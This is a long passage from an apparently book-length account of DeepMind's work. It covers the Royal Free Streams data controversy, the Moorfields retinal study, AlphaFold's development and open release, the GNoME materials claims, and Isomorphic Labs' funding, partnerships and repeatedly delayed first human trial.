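The evaluation found no sudden improvement in recovery or survival when the Royal Free introduced Streams. Recovery there improved gradually afterwards, but not significantly more than at Barnet. The clearest gain was that staff recognised 96.7% of emergency cases, up from 87.6%, and did so sooner.

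In a companion paper, the team estimated that the cost of care fell by £2,123 per patient, excluding the cost of the technology. The hospital had introduced a specialist response team and a treatment protocol along with the app, so nobody can tell how much of either gain was due to the software. Streams seems to have been a useful way to deliver information, but it had no demonstrated effect on patient survival.

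DeepMind eventually used American data for the machine-learning study it had once planned for the Royal Free. *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev et al., 2019) used de-identified records from more than 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The model predicted 55.8% of kidney injuries in hospital up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alerts for every correct one. Over 90% of the patients were men, so the model's accuracy for women is uncertain, and the researchers tested it only on past records.

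### The eye scans at Moorfields

DeepMind's project with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London began in 2016 on a different legal basis. Moorfields anonymised its scans before sharing them, and the partners obtained research approval and explained publicly what data they would use.

The scans came from optical coherence tomography, which uses light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina. Specialists read them to decide how urgently a patient needs treatment. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues divided the task between two neural networks (*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, 2018). The first learned from 877 scans that experts had marked by hand, and turned each new scan into a map of tissues and signs of disease. The second learned from 14,884 such maps to diagnose the patient and recommend one of four levels of urgency.

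The researchers tested the system on 997 patients and compared it with eight experts. The system recommended the wrong level of urgency for 5.5% of patients. The two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the scan, and did about as well as the system when they also had the patient's notes and a photograph of the eye.

The two-part design also helped with a common problem in medical AI, where a program trained on one machine's images fails on another's. The error rate rose to 46.6% on scans from a different manufacturer's machine, but fell to 3.4% after the team retrained only the first network.

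This was a strong scientific result, but the test used old scans, and no patient's treatment depended on it. DeepMind said that if trials succeeded, Moorfields could use the system free for five years at its 30 British sites. Mallaby partly blames worries about privacy for keeping the system out of clinics, but it would also have needed trials on new patients, approval as a medical device and a connection to hospital computers, all of which take years even without a scandal.

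### The move to Google and Suleyman's exit

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google Health, a new division of Google. Powles called this "trust demolition". DeepMind had promised never to link patients' records to Google's products, and the app that used those records would now become a Google product.

DeepMind replied that hospitals would still control the records and that nobody would combine them with Google's other data. There is no public evidence that anyone combined them, so Google may have kept the promise in its narrowest sense. But patients had probably taken it to mean that the lab would keep Google at a distance. DeepMind also disbanded the panel of outside reviewers it had appointed to restore trust.

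The Royal Free signed new agreements with Google in September 2019. About two months later it stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury, and by the end of January 2023 it had stopped using the app altogether.

Suleyman no longer ran the health team when he went on leave in August 2019. He moved to Google as a vice-president that December. In January 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate complaints that he bullied staff, and had taken away most of his management duties. Suleyman apologised, acknowledging that he had driven people too hard and that his management style had at times not been constructive.

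The complaints concerned his treatment of employees, and nothing published connects them to the handling of patient data. DeepMind has not released the lawyer's findings. Google gave him a senior post immediately afterwards, which may have suggested to staff that such complaints need not end a career. Schein thought employees notice this kind of signal.

### Good intentions or inexperience

One explanation for the Royal Free affair is that people who believed they were saving lives became careless about consent. Suleyman and King came close to saying so in their apology. The sequence of events supports this explanation. The trust began its privacy assessment on 8 October 2015, after signing the agreement, and the partners started testing with real patients before registering the app with the medicines regulator. Suleyman's ambitions also went far beyond one app, and by September 2016 he was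 telling an audience that DeepMind wanted to "radically transform the NHS".

The other explanation is that DeepMind had never worked with hospital records and relied on a hospital that had. The trust was legally responsible, and its managers misjudged the rules. Hughes described the live feed as a shortcut, because a contractor was already sending the trust's data to University College London and redirecting it was easier than building a new connection. The Moorfields project also suggests that the lab could learn quickly.

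In a 2017 Memex post, *Corporate candour and public sector cant*, the technology columnist John Naughton argued that the Royal Free and DeepMind were each "unduly overawed by the other", and that in their eagerness they ignored the rules or did not know them.

Inexperience explains the first mistake reasonably well, but DeepMind's staff knew that research needed separate permission. In the month the records arrived, the company applied for ethics approval for its machine-learning study and promised to remove or disguise patients' identities. Staff treated Streams differently because it was a tool for clinicians, and confidence in its benefits probably made that distinction easy to accept.

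Inexperience is a weaker excuse for what DeepMind and Google said after *New Scientist* published the terms. They kept describing a kidney app, although the agreement and the memorandum allowed for much more. Commercial interest may also have mattered. Powles and Hodson read the memorandum as giving DeepMind data for machine learning and a place to test products. A sincere wish to help patients was compatible with that interest and may have made it harder for the staff to notice.

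### Clinical service or basic science

DeepMind said the affair had taught it lessons about openness and public involvement. Its later choices suggest it also learned that a clinical service was a poor fit for a research lab. A service has to keep working after the interesting problem is solved. With Streams, DeepMind employees had to investigate reports of problems such as a blood test filed under the wrong patient's name, and they needed each hospital's agreement to continue.

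After 2019 Google ran the service, and DeepMind continued to publish medical research. In 2021 Hassabis returned to medicine through a separate company for drug discovery. The lab's protein project had begun in 2016, before the ruling, so the ruling did not cause its turn to biology. But the project avoided both difficulties Suleyman's team had faced. Biologists had already published the protein structures DeepMind needed, and the lab could complete and release its program without asking a hospital to use it.

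## AlphaFold: choosing, solving and giving away a scientific problem

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a living cell. Each is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, and a gene specifies their order. The chain folds within milliseconds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence alone should determine the final shape. Biologists spent the next half-century trying to calculate the shape from the sequence, until DeepMind's program AlphaFold did so reliably for most proteins.

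Protein shape matters in medicine because most drugs work by attaching to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface, and changing what it does. A chemist who knows the shape of the pocket can look for a molecule that fits. Faulty folding also contributes to some diseases, including Alzheimer's and cystic fibrosis.

Before AlphaFold, scientists had to measure a protein's shape to be nearly certain of it. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they grow the protein into crystals, fire X-rays at them and work out the shape from the resulting pattern. *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020) cites an estimate of 12 months and $120,000 per protein. By then biologists knew of more than 200 million proteins and had measured the shapes of fewer than 200,000.

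### How Hassabis chose the problem

Hassabis first heard about protein folding as a student at Cambridge, from a friend who talked about it obsessively over table football in the pub. In 2009, while doing research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he came across Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington in which people with no training in biology fold proteins for points. In several cases the players found better structures than the computer programs of the time.

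Protein folding meets the first of Hassabis's three conditions for a suitable problem, a vast space of possible answers. In their published conversation, Hassabis and Manyika put the number of possible shapes for an average protein at about 10^300, compared with 10^170 positions in Go. A computer that had tested a trillion shapes a second since the universe began would have checked fewer than 10^30. Yet real proteins fold almost at once, so some regularities must rule out nearly all the other shapes, and a neural network might learn those regularities.

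The second condition, enough data or a simulator to learn from, was less clearly met. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held about 150,000 measured structures by Hassabis's count. Kahn gives 170,000 for late 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower figure of about 100,000 unique proteins, because the archive contains many near-duplicates. All of these totals are small for machine learning. Hassabis told the Stanford audience, in the conversation McDowell published, that most people expected to wait another 10 or 20 years for enough data and the right algorithms. A simulator could not make up for the lack of data, because simulating the physics of even a medium-sized protein takes too much computing power.

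Hassabis names free energy as the clear objective that the third condition requires. A protein tends to settle into a low-energy shape, so a program could in principle search for the shape with the lowest energy.

Hassabis also asks whether a solution would matter enough. He compares knowledge to a tree and looks for "root node" problems, whose solution opens new branches of research. Protein structure qualifies because so much of biology depends on it. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's science division, was already using the term in 2020, before Hassabis won the Nobel Prize.

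The three conditions may have been formulated more in hindsight. Hassabis (2024) presented them in his Nobel lecture slides, under the heading "Taking a step back", as the essence of what the lab's systems had been doing. If he derived them from AlphaGo and AlphaFold, they would naturally fit both.

John Moult, the biologist who co-founded CASP, suggests another reason for the choice. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, he says that DeepMind picked a problem where it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded, and "genuinely show themselves" as well as the world. Few scientific problems have an independent test like CASP, which has been running for more than twenty years.

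### The start of the project

Work on AlphaFold began, as Hassabis says, as soon as he returned from the Go match in Seoul in March 2016. A documentary crew filmed him there on 13 March telling David Silver that he was sure they could solve protein folding now. DeepMind formed a team that year, and John Jumper, who later led it, joined in 2017. Scientific American dates the start to 2018, probably because outsiders first saw AlphaFold at CASP that year.

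The team began with about half a dozen machine-learning researchers and engineers. Hassabis told Kahn that starting with generalists was part of the lab's philosophy, and joked that it had former physicists and biologists "lying around". Jumper was closer to a specialist. He had worked on protein simulations at a private research laboratory in New York and earned a doctorate in Chicago under two experts in protein folding. According to *Inside DeepMind's four-year mission to solve one of biology's greatest challenges* (Williams, 2020), he was one of only two people on the eventual team of 20 with a background in biology. He wondered whether to teach the others what a protein was, but found that after a year or more on the problem most of them had become structural biologists anyway.

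The team's first instinct was to use deep reinforcement learning, which had worked for Go. It did not suit proteins because AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself and, as Hassabis said, folding is not a two-player game. The team switched to supervised learning, in which a network studies examples with known answers, here the structures in the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind had built its reputation on reinforcement learning, so dropping it is good evidence that the team cared more about proteins than about proving the lab's favourite technique right. Jumper told Williams that the project was about finding something that worked, "not about solving it in the right way".

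### The first AlphaFold

The 2018 program relied on a clue from evolution. Many species have versions of the same protein with slightly different sequences. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together across these versions, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one amino acid has to fit the other. Other researchers were already using neural networks to predict such contacts.

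DeepMind's network predicted the distance between every pair of amino acids, which carries more information than whether the two are in contact. Jinbo Xu, an academic in Chicago, had independently proposed something similar. A second network predicted angles. The program then turned the predictions into a score, much like an energy, and adjusted the shape of the chain to make the score as low as possible.

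CASP measured how well this worked. Every two years its organisers collect structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and give competitors only the sequences. The assessors do not know which team made which prediction. Their main score is the global distance test, or GDT. After laying the predicted structure over the measured one, they calculate

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

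where P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the correct position, P2 the percentage within 2, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If 60% of a protein's amino acids were within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction would score 82.5. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that scores around 20 are largely random, and that at about 50 the overall fold is correct. Moult treats 90 as equivalent to a measurement, though Lupas and colleagues put the line at 95.

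At CASP13, in 2018, AlphaFold made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest proteins, while the next team did so for three. This surprised a field that consisted mostly of small academic groups. But Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the following contest, call the gain "more incremental than transformational", since AlphaFold's model was the best for only about a third of all the proteins. It matched the accuracy of crystallography for about three of the 104.

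### Starting again

DeepMind kept working on the problem after winning its chosen contest. Jumper told Kahn that the team wanted "a system that matters to biologists", and a program that was often wrong was of limited use to them. DeepMind put him in charge of a larger team.

According to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, the team first tried to improve the 2018 program but could not get much further, then designed a new one. For three months nothing beat the old results, and Jumper said people were "starting to really panic". Then a few ideas helped a little, and within six months the new system was clearly better. Over the next two years, the team continued to alternate between about three months of no progress and three of rapid gains.

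Hassabis told Kahn that he handled such plateaus by alternating between two modes. In "strike mode" the team improved the existing system as far as it could. When the gains ran out, he switched to "creative mode", stopped pressing for results and accepted that scores might fall while people tried unusual ideas. DeepMind planned in six-month cycles, so a team could go three months without progress before its next plan was due. Few academic groups could have kept 20 people on one problem through repeated plateaus, and most companies would have wanted a product.

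The author lists show how much the AlphaFold team changed between versions. Jumper (2024), in *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, names 19 people for the first AlphaFold. The paper on the second has 34 authors, only 11 of whom were on the earlier list, including Silver and Kavukcuoglu.

AlphaFold 2 works roughly as follows:

1. It searches databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the protein and lines them up, so that matching amino acids are in the same column.
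2. It builds two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein.
3. Forty-eight blocks of the network pass information between the tables. Amino acids that change together in the first table affect the estimates for pairs in the second. The network also considers amino acids in threes, because the distance from A to C can't be greater than A to B plus B to C.
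4. Another part of the network treats each amino acid as a loose piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them until they form a shape.
5. The program feeds the result back in and repeats the process three more times.
6. It estimates how accurate each part of the structure is.

Jumper and colleagues trained the whole network together, so that every part learned to improve the final shape. The 2018 program had learned distances and angles first and assembled the shape afterwards. Mohammed AlQuraishi, an outside researcher, had suggested joint training after CASP13. Because data was limited, the team also used an early version to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences. The final version learned from the high-confidence predictions as well as from real measurements.

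Hassabis describes AlphaFold as a search that a learned model guides towards an objective, as in AlphaGo. The 2018 program fits this description well because it adjusted a shape to minimise a score. AlphaFold 2 fits it loosely. For difficult proteins it rearranges the structure over many layers, which is a kind of search, but it was trained to match measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, and free energy played little part in that objective. When the team applied a standard energy calculation at the end, it corrected impossible bonds but did not make the predictions more accurate. Matching measured structures still meets the condition about a clear objective.

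### The results of 2020

On 21 November 2019, Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who prepared the team's tests, found that the program had predicted many of about 50 new structures to within 1.5 ångströms. She felt sick because she assumed some of the answers had leaked into the training data. The team searched for a mistake for several days and found none.

AlphaFold was tested again in March 2020, when DeepMind published predictions for little-studied proteins of the new coronavirus. A biologist wrote to say that one model was wrong in three ways, citing a 2006 paper. The team spent a frantic month trying and failing to make the program produce the expected shape. Then a new measurement showed that researchers had misinterpreted the older experiments and that AlphaFold had been almost entirely right.

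At CASP14 that year, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all proteins and 87 on the hardest group. On proteins of medium difficulty, the best predictions from other groups averaged about 75. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a 2025 review, identifies the runner-up as David Baker's group at the University of Washington. The table includes the summed z-score from *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, which adds up how far a team's predictions scored above the average entry.

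| Contest | Measure | DeepMind | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP13, 2018 | Best prediction among the 43 hardest proteins | 25 | 3 |
| CASP14, 2020 | Median error in the protein's backbone, in ångströms | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| CASP14, 2020 | Summed z-score | 244.0 | 92.1 |

Some assessors suspected cheating. Andrei Lupas offered a test that nobody could have rigged, using a protein whose structure was not in any database. His laboratory had X-ray data for the protein but had failed for almost ten years to work out its structure. With AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, he told Kahn, the structure "fell out within half an hour".

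In October 2024 Hassabis and Jumper received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. Baker received the other half for designing new proteins by computer. Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* (2024) notes that he had also worked on a rival prediction program, RoseTTAFold.

Nobody can know how long academics would have taken without DeepMind. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in the field, said in 2020 that the advance had come decades before many people expected. But other groups had raised their scores by about ten points in two years, partly by adopting deep learning after CASP13. DeepMind owed the most to people who never entered the contest, the scientists who produced its training data. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, emphasises the decades of laboratory work behind that data. At $120,000 each, 100,000 unique structures would have cost about $12 billion, most of it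 public money.

The project took little of the lab's resources. Its team of 20 was about 2% of DeepMind's staff, which numbered more than 1,000 in 2020. The final training ran for about eleven days on 128 of Google's AI processor cores. AlphaFold is the best evidence that DeepMind meant what it said about science, but it does not show that most of its employees worked on science.

### Giving away 200 million structures

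In July 2021 DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 and opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research centre near Cambridge. The first release covered humans and several other much-studied organisms, and within about a year the database held predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. EMBL (2025), the institute's parent organisation, reports that more than three million people in over 190 countries have used it. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that three million researchers use AlphaFold "pretty much every day", but EMBL's figure counts everyone who has ever used the database, not daily users.

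He justified the decision by saying that no single organisation could have explored more than a fraction of the uses, and that it was right to give something back because DeepMind had trained the program on public data. He said it "wasn't even a question" for him, and that Google's executives loved science and made it "an easy discussion".

In November 2020, though, Hassabis told Kahn that DeepMind had not yet worked out how to make AlphaFold 2 available and was considering a commercial product or partnership, which should be "hugely useful" to large drug companies. A spokesperson told Williams that the lab was "still thinking through these questions". Hassabis may have intended from the start to publish the structures and sell something else, but these statements show more deliberation than he now remembers.

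Scientific American reports that the decision caused friction inside Google, because AlphaFold brought prestige but little direct revenue. The magazine does not say who objected or when. Both accounts could be true if executives agreed readily in 2021 and came to regret it once they needed more money and computers for chatbots.

Google could also easily afford to produce the structures it gave away. Jumper and colleagues report that predicting a typical protein's structure takes about one minute on a graphics chip. At that rate, 200 million would take one chip about 380 years, or 4,000 chips five weeks, not counting the database searches. The greater cost was the income Google might have earned by selling access, and nobody has published an estimate of that. Measuring every structure by crystallography at $120,000 each would cost $24 trillion, but that figure is a poor guide to market value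 because no one would pay to measure them all.

### The restrictions on AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind was less open with the next version, AlphaFold 3, which it developed with Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery. They published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without the code. The program predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs.

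Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website. At first they were limited to ten non-commercial predictions a day and could not test possible drug molecules of their own. Kohli told *Nature* that the lab had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery.

Stephanie Wankowicz and nine other scientists protested in an open letter to *Nature*, which more than 1,000 people signed. They argued that without the code, readers could not check the results or build on them, and that the journal had ignored its own policy. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without receiving it. The journal's editors replied that much research in private companies is never published, and that publishing it has some value even with restrictions.

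Within days of the protest, Google DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3's code for academic use within six months. It released the code that November and let academics apply for the model's weights, the numbers it had learned in training. Companies still could not use them, although they can use AlphaFold 2. Independent groups have since built their own versions.

Both of Hassabis's reasons for giving AlphaFold 2 away also applied to AlphaFold 3. The team had again trained on the public Protein Data Bank, and no single organisation could exploit all the model's uses. The main difference was that AlphaFold 3 could predict how a drug binds to its target, and Isomorphic's business depended on doing that better than its competitors. A company is entitled to protect such an advantage, and many never publish at all. But the episode suggests that DeepMind shared its scientific work most freely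 when no Alphabet business needed it.

### What "solved" means

Moult announced in 2020 that the problem of predicting protein structures was largely solved. Lupas and colleagues agree that it is solved for most single protein chains, provided that AlphaFold can consult the databases and the protein has a stable shape. They dismiss as a matter of semantics the objection that AlphaFold predicts shapes without explaining how proteins fold.

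Even within these limits, AlphaFold 2's accuracy varies. It falls substantially when the databases hold fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it was also much lower for proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold gave a confident prediction for 58%. Many of the rest probably belong to stretches with no fixed shape. A database of 200 million predicted structures therefore contains a great deal that biologists should treat with caution, and the program's confidence scores show which parts are less reliable.

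A larger limitation is that AlphaFold usually predicts one fixed structure, while many proteins change shape as they work. Abramson and colleagues give the example of a protein that is open on its own and closes around a drug molecule. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape with or without the drug. It can also predict orderly structures in regions that have none, though it usually marks these predictions as low-confidence. For some antibodies, it needs as many as 1,000 attempts to produce its best prediction.

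AlphaFold's lead in the contest has narrowed too. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, a 2025 analysis of the 2024 contest, ranks the public AlphaFold3 server in the top 20% of entrants for easy and medium targets, but only in the top 30–40% for hard ones.

A structure is also only an early step towards a medicine. It can suggest where a drug might attach, but chemists still have to find a molecule that attaches there, reaches the right part of the body and does no serious harm. They must also have chosen the right protein, since blocking one that has little to do with the disease will not help the patient. Researchers can settle several of these questions only through clinical trials, which take years however quickly they get the structure.

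In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis gave examples of research that used AlphaFold, including work on the structure of the nuclear pore (a large gateway into the cell's nucleus), a discovery about fertilisation, and a protein "syringe" for delivering molecules into cells. He also cited work on neglected diseases, where AlphaFold lets researchers skip the slow work of measuring structures and start looking for drugs sooner. These are valuable aids to research, but none is yet a treatment.

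Moult told Scientific American that the break-up of the AlphaFold team in 2026 did not surprise him, because DeepMind had finished what it set out to do. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose methods helped lead to AlphaFold, said she would have done the same. Moult added that there was "a whole string" of related problems that nobody had fully solved.

### GNoME and the search for new materials

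Hassabis and Manyika list materials design among the problems that meet the conditions. Google DeepMind had tried it in 2023 with a program called GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration). Amil Merchant and colleagues described the program that November in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. They were looking for new inorganic crystals of the kind used in batteries, solar cells and computer chips.

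On paper, finding stable crystals suits AI even better than predicting protein structures does. Chemists can combine the elements in an enormous number of ways. GNoME's researchers had databases of tens of thousands of stable crystals to start from. Unlike the protein team, they also had a practical simulator, a standard method that uses quantum mechanics to estimate a crystal's energy. Their objective was clear too, because a crystal counts as stable if it has less energy than any mixture of other substances it could break down into.

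GNoME proposed candidates, often by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimated their energy. The researchers checked the promising ones with the simulator, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. By the end, more than 80% of the structures the network selected passed. The team reported 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 that were the most stable and so the best for laboratories to try making. Google DeepMind compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures.

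Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known substances, and many contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to the word "material", which chemists usually reserve for something with a demonstrated function. But they thought the basic method was sound and that a list of this length probably contained some interesting compounds.

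A related dispute concerned the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, which used predictions from GNoME and a public database to choose its targets. Its team reported in 2023 that the robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues, including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the data in 2024 and concluded that the robots had made no new compounds. They argued that in many cases the predicted crystal had its atoms in a regular order, but the sample was a known compound with the same atoms mixed at random. Google DeepMind did not run the A-Lab, so the lab's errors are not direct evidence against GNoME. But the simulator also assumes a regular order, so some of GNoME's predictions may have the same fault.

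GNoME met all three of Hassabis's conditions and did well at its stated objective, but low energy in a simulation is only a stand-in for what chemists want, a substance they can make and use. AlphaFold's objective nearly matched what biologists wanted, because an accurate protein structure is useful in itself. The protein team also had CASP, where outsiders held the answers and could identify wrong predictions. No comparable contest existed for new materials, and GNoME's developers announced how many they had predicted before chemists had assessed them.

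## Isomorphic Labs and the aim of curing all disease

In November 2021 Alphabet created a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, to design drugs with AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold had given biologists the shapes of proteins, but DeepMind did not make medicines and had handed its hospital app to Google. Hassabis became chief executive of Isomorphic Labs while continuing to run DeepMind.

### Why Alphabet set up a second company

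Soon after AlphaFold 2 succeeded, Hassabis and Colin Murdoch, DeepMind's chief business officer, gathered a group of employees to look for uses for it. They spent several months identifying parts of drug discovery where AI might help, then took a business plan to DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet. Murdoch told CNBC that Alphabet "thought it was a phenomenal idea" (*Inside Isomorphic Labs, the secretive AI life sciences startup*, NBC Philadelphia).

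In the founding announcement from Isomorphic Labs (2021), Hassabis wrote that DeepMind's methods were now powerful enough for real-world problems, and that a new company, which he called a "commercial venture", would bring "dedicated focus and resources" to drug development. A separate company also made practical sense because drug development needs medicinal chemists, laboratories and investors who can wait many years for income.

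Alphabet already owned Verily, which develops health technology, and Calico, which studies ageing. Earlier that year Google had closed Google Health, the division that had absorbed DeepMind's hospital team (Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*). In April Hassabis had told DeepMind's staff that the lab would not become independent, but seven months later Alphabet gave him a separate company for work that Google's search and advertising businesses did not depend on.

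Hassabis said Isomorphic Labs would rethink drug discovery "from first principles" and eventually try to understand "some of the fundamental mechanisms of life", which sounds like DeepMind's scientific mission. He also described its mission as to "find cures for some of humanity's most devastating diseases". Neither description included curing all diseases. Mathematicians call two things with the same structure isomorphic, and the company's name comes from Hassabis's belief that biology and information science may share an underlying structure.

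DeepMind supplied the founding leaders and the first models, but some of the employees who had planned the company stayed at DeepMind, and Hassabis and Murdoch had to hire a team from scratch. The team had just over a dozen members in early 2022 and more than 200 by spring 2025. Isomorphic Labs (2022) announced the first senior appointments, which combined expertise in chemistry and machine learning. Miles Congreve, a chemist who had co-invented the breast cancer drug Kisqali, became chief scientific officer, and Max Jaderberg came from DeepMind to run machine learning.

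Murdoch served as Isomorphic's president while he was still DeepMind's chief business officer. Jaderberg succeeded him in January 2026, according to Isomorphic Labs (2025). Hassabis had said he would be chief executive for the company's "initial phase", and he still held the post five years later.

### From a protein's shape to a medicine

Hassabis told Fortune in January 2026 that knowing a protein's structure is "only one small part" of drug discovery. He estimated that it takes ten years on average to go from understanding a target (the protein a drug should act on) to a market-ready drug, and that only about 10% of drugs succeed.

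The trial figures in the table come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), via AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Companies seldom publish failures that occur before trials, so comparable rates for the earlier stages are hard to find.

| Stage | What it has to establish | Typical time | Share that moves on | Role of Isomorphic's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Whether acting on this protein would help patients | Varies widely | Seldom published | Limited so far |
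| Designing a molecule | Whether it binds to the target and could work as a drug | Often several years | Seldom published | Central |
| Preclinical tests | Whether it looks safe enough in cells and animals to try in people | Often a year or more | Seldom published | Help to choose what to test |
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | Cannot replace the trial |
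| Phase 2 | Signs of benefit and side effects, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Cannot replace the trial |
| Phase 3 | Benefit over the alternative, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Cannot replace the trial |

Multiplying the three rates gives a drug entering Phase 1 about a 6% to 7% chance of passing all three trials. A 2021 newsletter item, *DeepMind Doubles Down on AlphaFold*, gives 6.2%, while Isomorphic's 2022 announcement puts the share that wins approval at about 12%. Such estimates vary with the period and the kinds of drugs they cover, but in all of them most drugs that enter human trials fail.

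Isomorphic's models help most with the second stage. Chemists could in theory make about 10^60 small molecules that might serve as drugs. A conventional company screens a library of between 100,000 and a billion, at most one part in 10^51 of the total, then spends years adjusting the most promising ones. Jaderberg says Isomorphic's software can search the larger space in days, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！* (2026), a Chinese report on his review of the company's first five years.

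The software, called IsoDDE (Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine), builds on AlphaFold 3, which predicts where a small molecule will sit on a protein. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly the molecule will bind, which helps chemists decide which molecules to make. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) summarises the company's own tests. On the proteins least like those in the training data, IsoDDE placed the molecule correctly about half the time, against about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. The gap was smaller on familiar proteins. IsoDDE could also find "cryptic" pockets, which are hidden when a protein is on its own and could give drugs new places to attach.

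A molecule that binds tightly to its target can still make a bad drug. It may not dissolve, the gut may not absorb it, the liver may break it down too quickly, or it may bind to other proteins and do harm. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says IsoDDE helps its scientists design molecules with "optimal drug-like properties", which would mean avoiding these problems. But the results it highlighted in February 2026 concerned structure, binding and pockets, so outsiders have much less evidence about toxicity and absorption.

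Choosing the drug target may be the hardest part to automate, and a wrong choice may become apparent only in Phase 2 trials, when patients do not get better. In November 2026 the company said it would expand into "new biology" and recruit partners to study how diseases work, so it evidently considers this work unfinished.

### Money and partners

Isomorphic has had no difficulty raising money. Alphabet has never revealed how much it invested in 2021. Since then the company has announced three rounds, which add up to $7.7 billion:

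| Date | Amount | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital |
| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital |

Alphabet invested again in the latest round, as did the British government's Sovereign AI Fund. Isomorphic Labs did not disclose its valuation, but Bloomberg had reported that the round would value it at about $50 billion (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*).

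Income from drug companies has been much smaller. In 2024 Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million. Isomorphic said the two deals could be worth nearly $3 billion, excluding royalties, so the upfront payments were about 3% of that. The rest depends on reaching agreed milestones. Novartis expanded its agreement in February 2025, and Johnson & Johnson signed one in January 2026. MSD followed in November, two days after the $5 billion round, based on the date given in TrustList's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion Series C*. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reports that MSD will combine its own data with IsoDDE in cancer research.

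These partnerships are some evidence that the technology is useful, because large drug companies have their own chemists to judge it. They are weaker evidence that it will produce medicines, since companies that size risk little by paying a few tens of millions of dollars to find out.

Isomorphic's ambitions have grown with its funds. In 2021 Hassabis expected the company to sell services to drug companies rather than develop drugs itself. By 2025 it was designing its own drugs for cancer and immune disorders, and planned to license them to others after early trials. Hassabis counted 17 active programmes in January 2026 and more than 20 in November, when he said he wanted a platform "to do hundreds of drugs a year". Isomorphic has not named any candidate it intends to test in people, and has not published the data behind what it calls positive preclinical results.

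### Forecasts of the first human trial

Isomorphic's leaders have been predicting a first trial since January 2025.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Hassabis hopes to have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025 | No trial began that year |
| July 2025 | Murdoch says the company is "getting very close" to testing drugs in people | No trial announced in the next 16 months |
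| January 2026 | Hassabis expects the first trials by the end of 2026 | None announced by late November |
| April 2026 | Jaderberg says human studies are near but gives no firm date | None announced by late November |
| May 2026 | The company still aims to start by the end of 2026 | None announced by late November |
| November 2026 | Hassabis gives no updated target and promises more news in 2027 | Still open |

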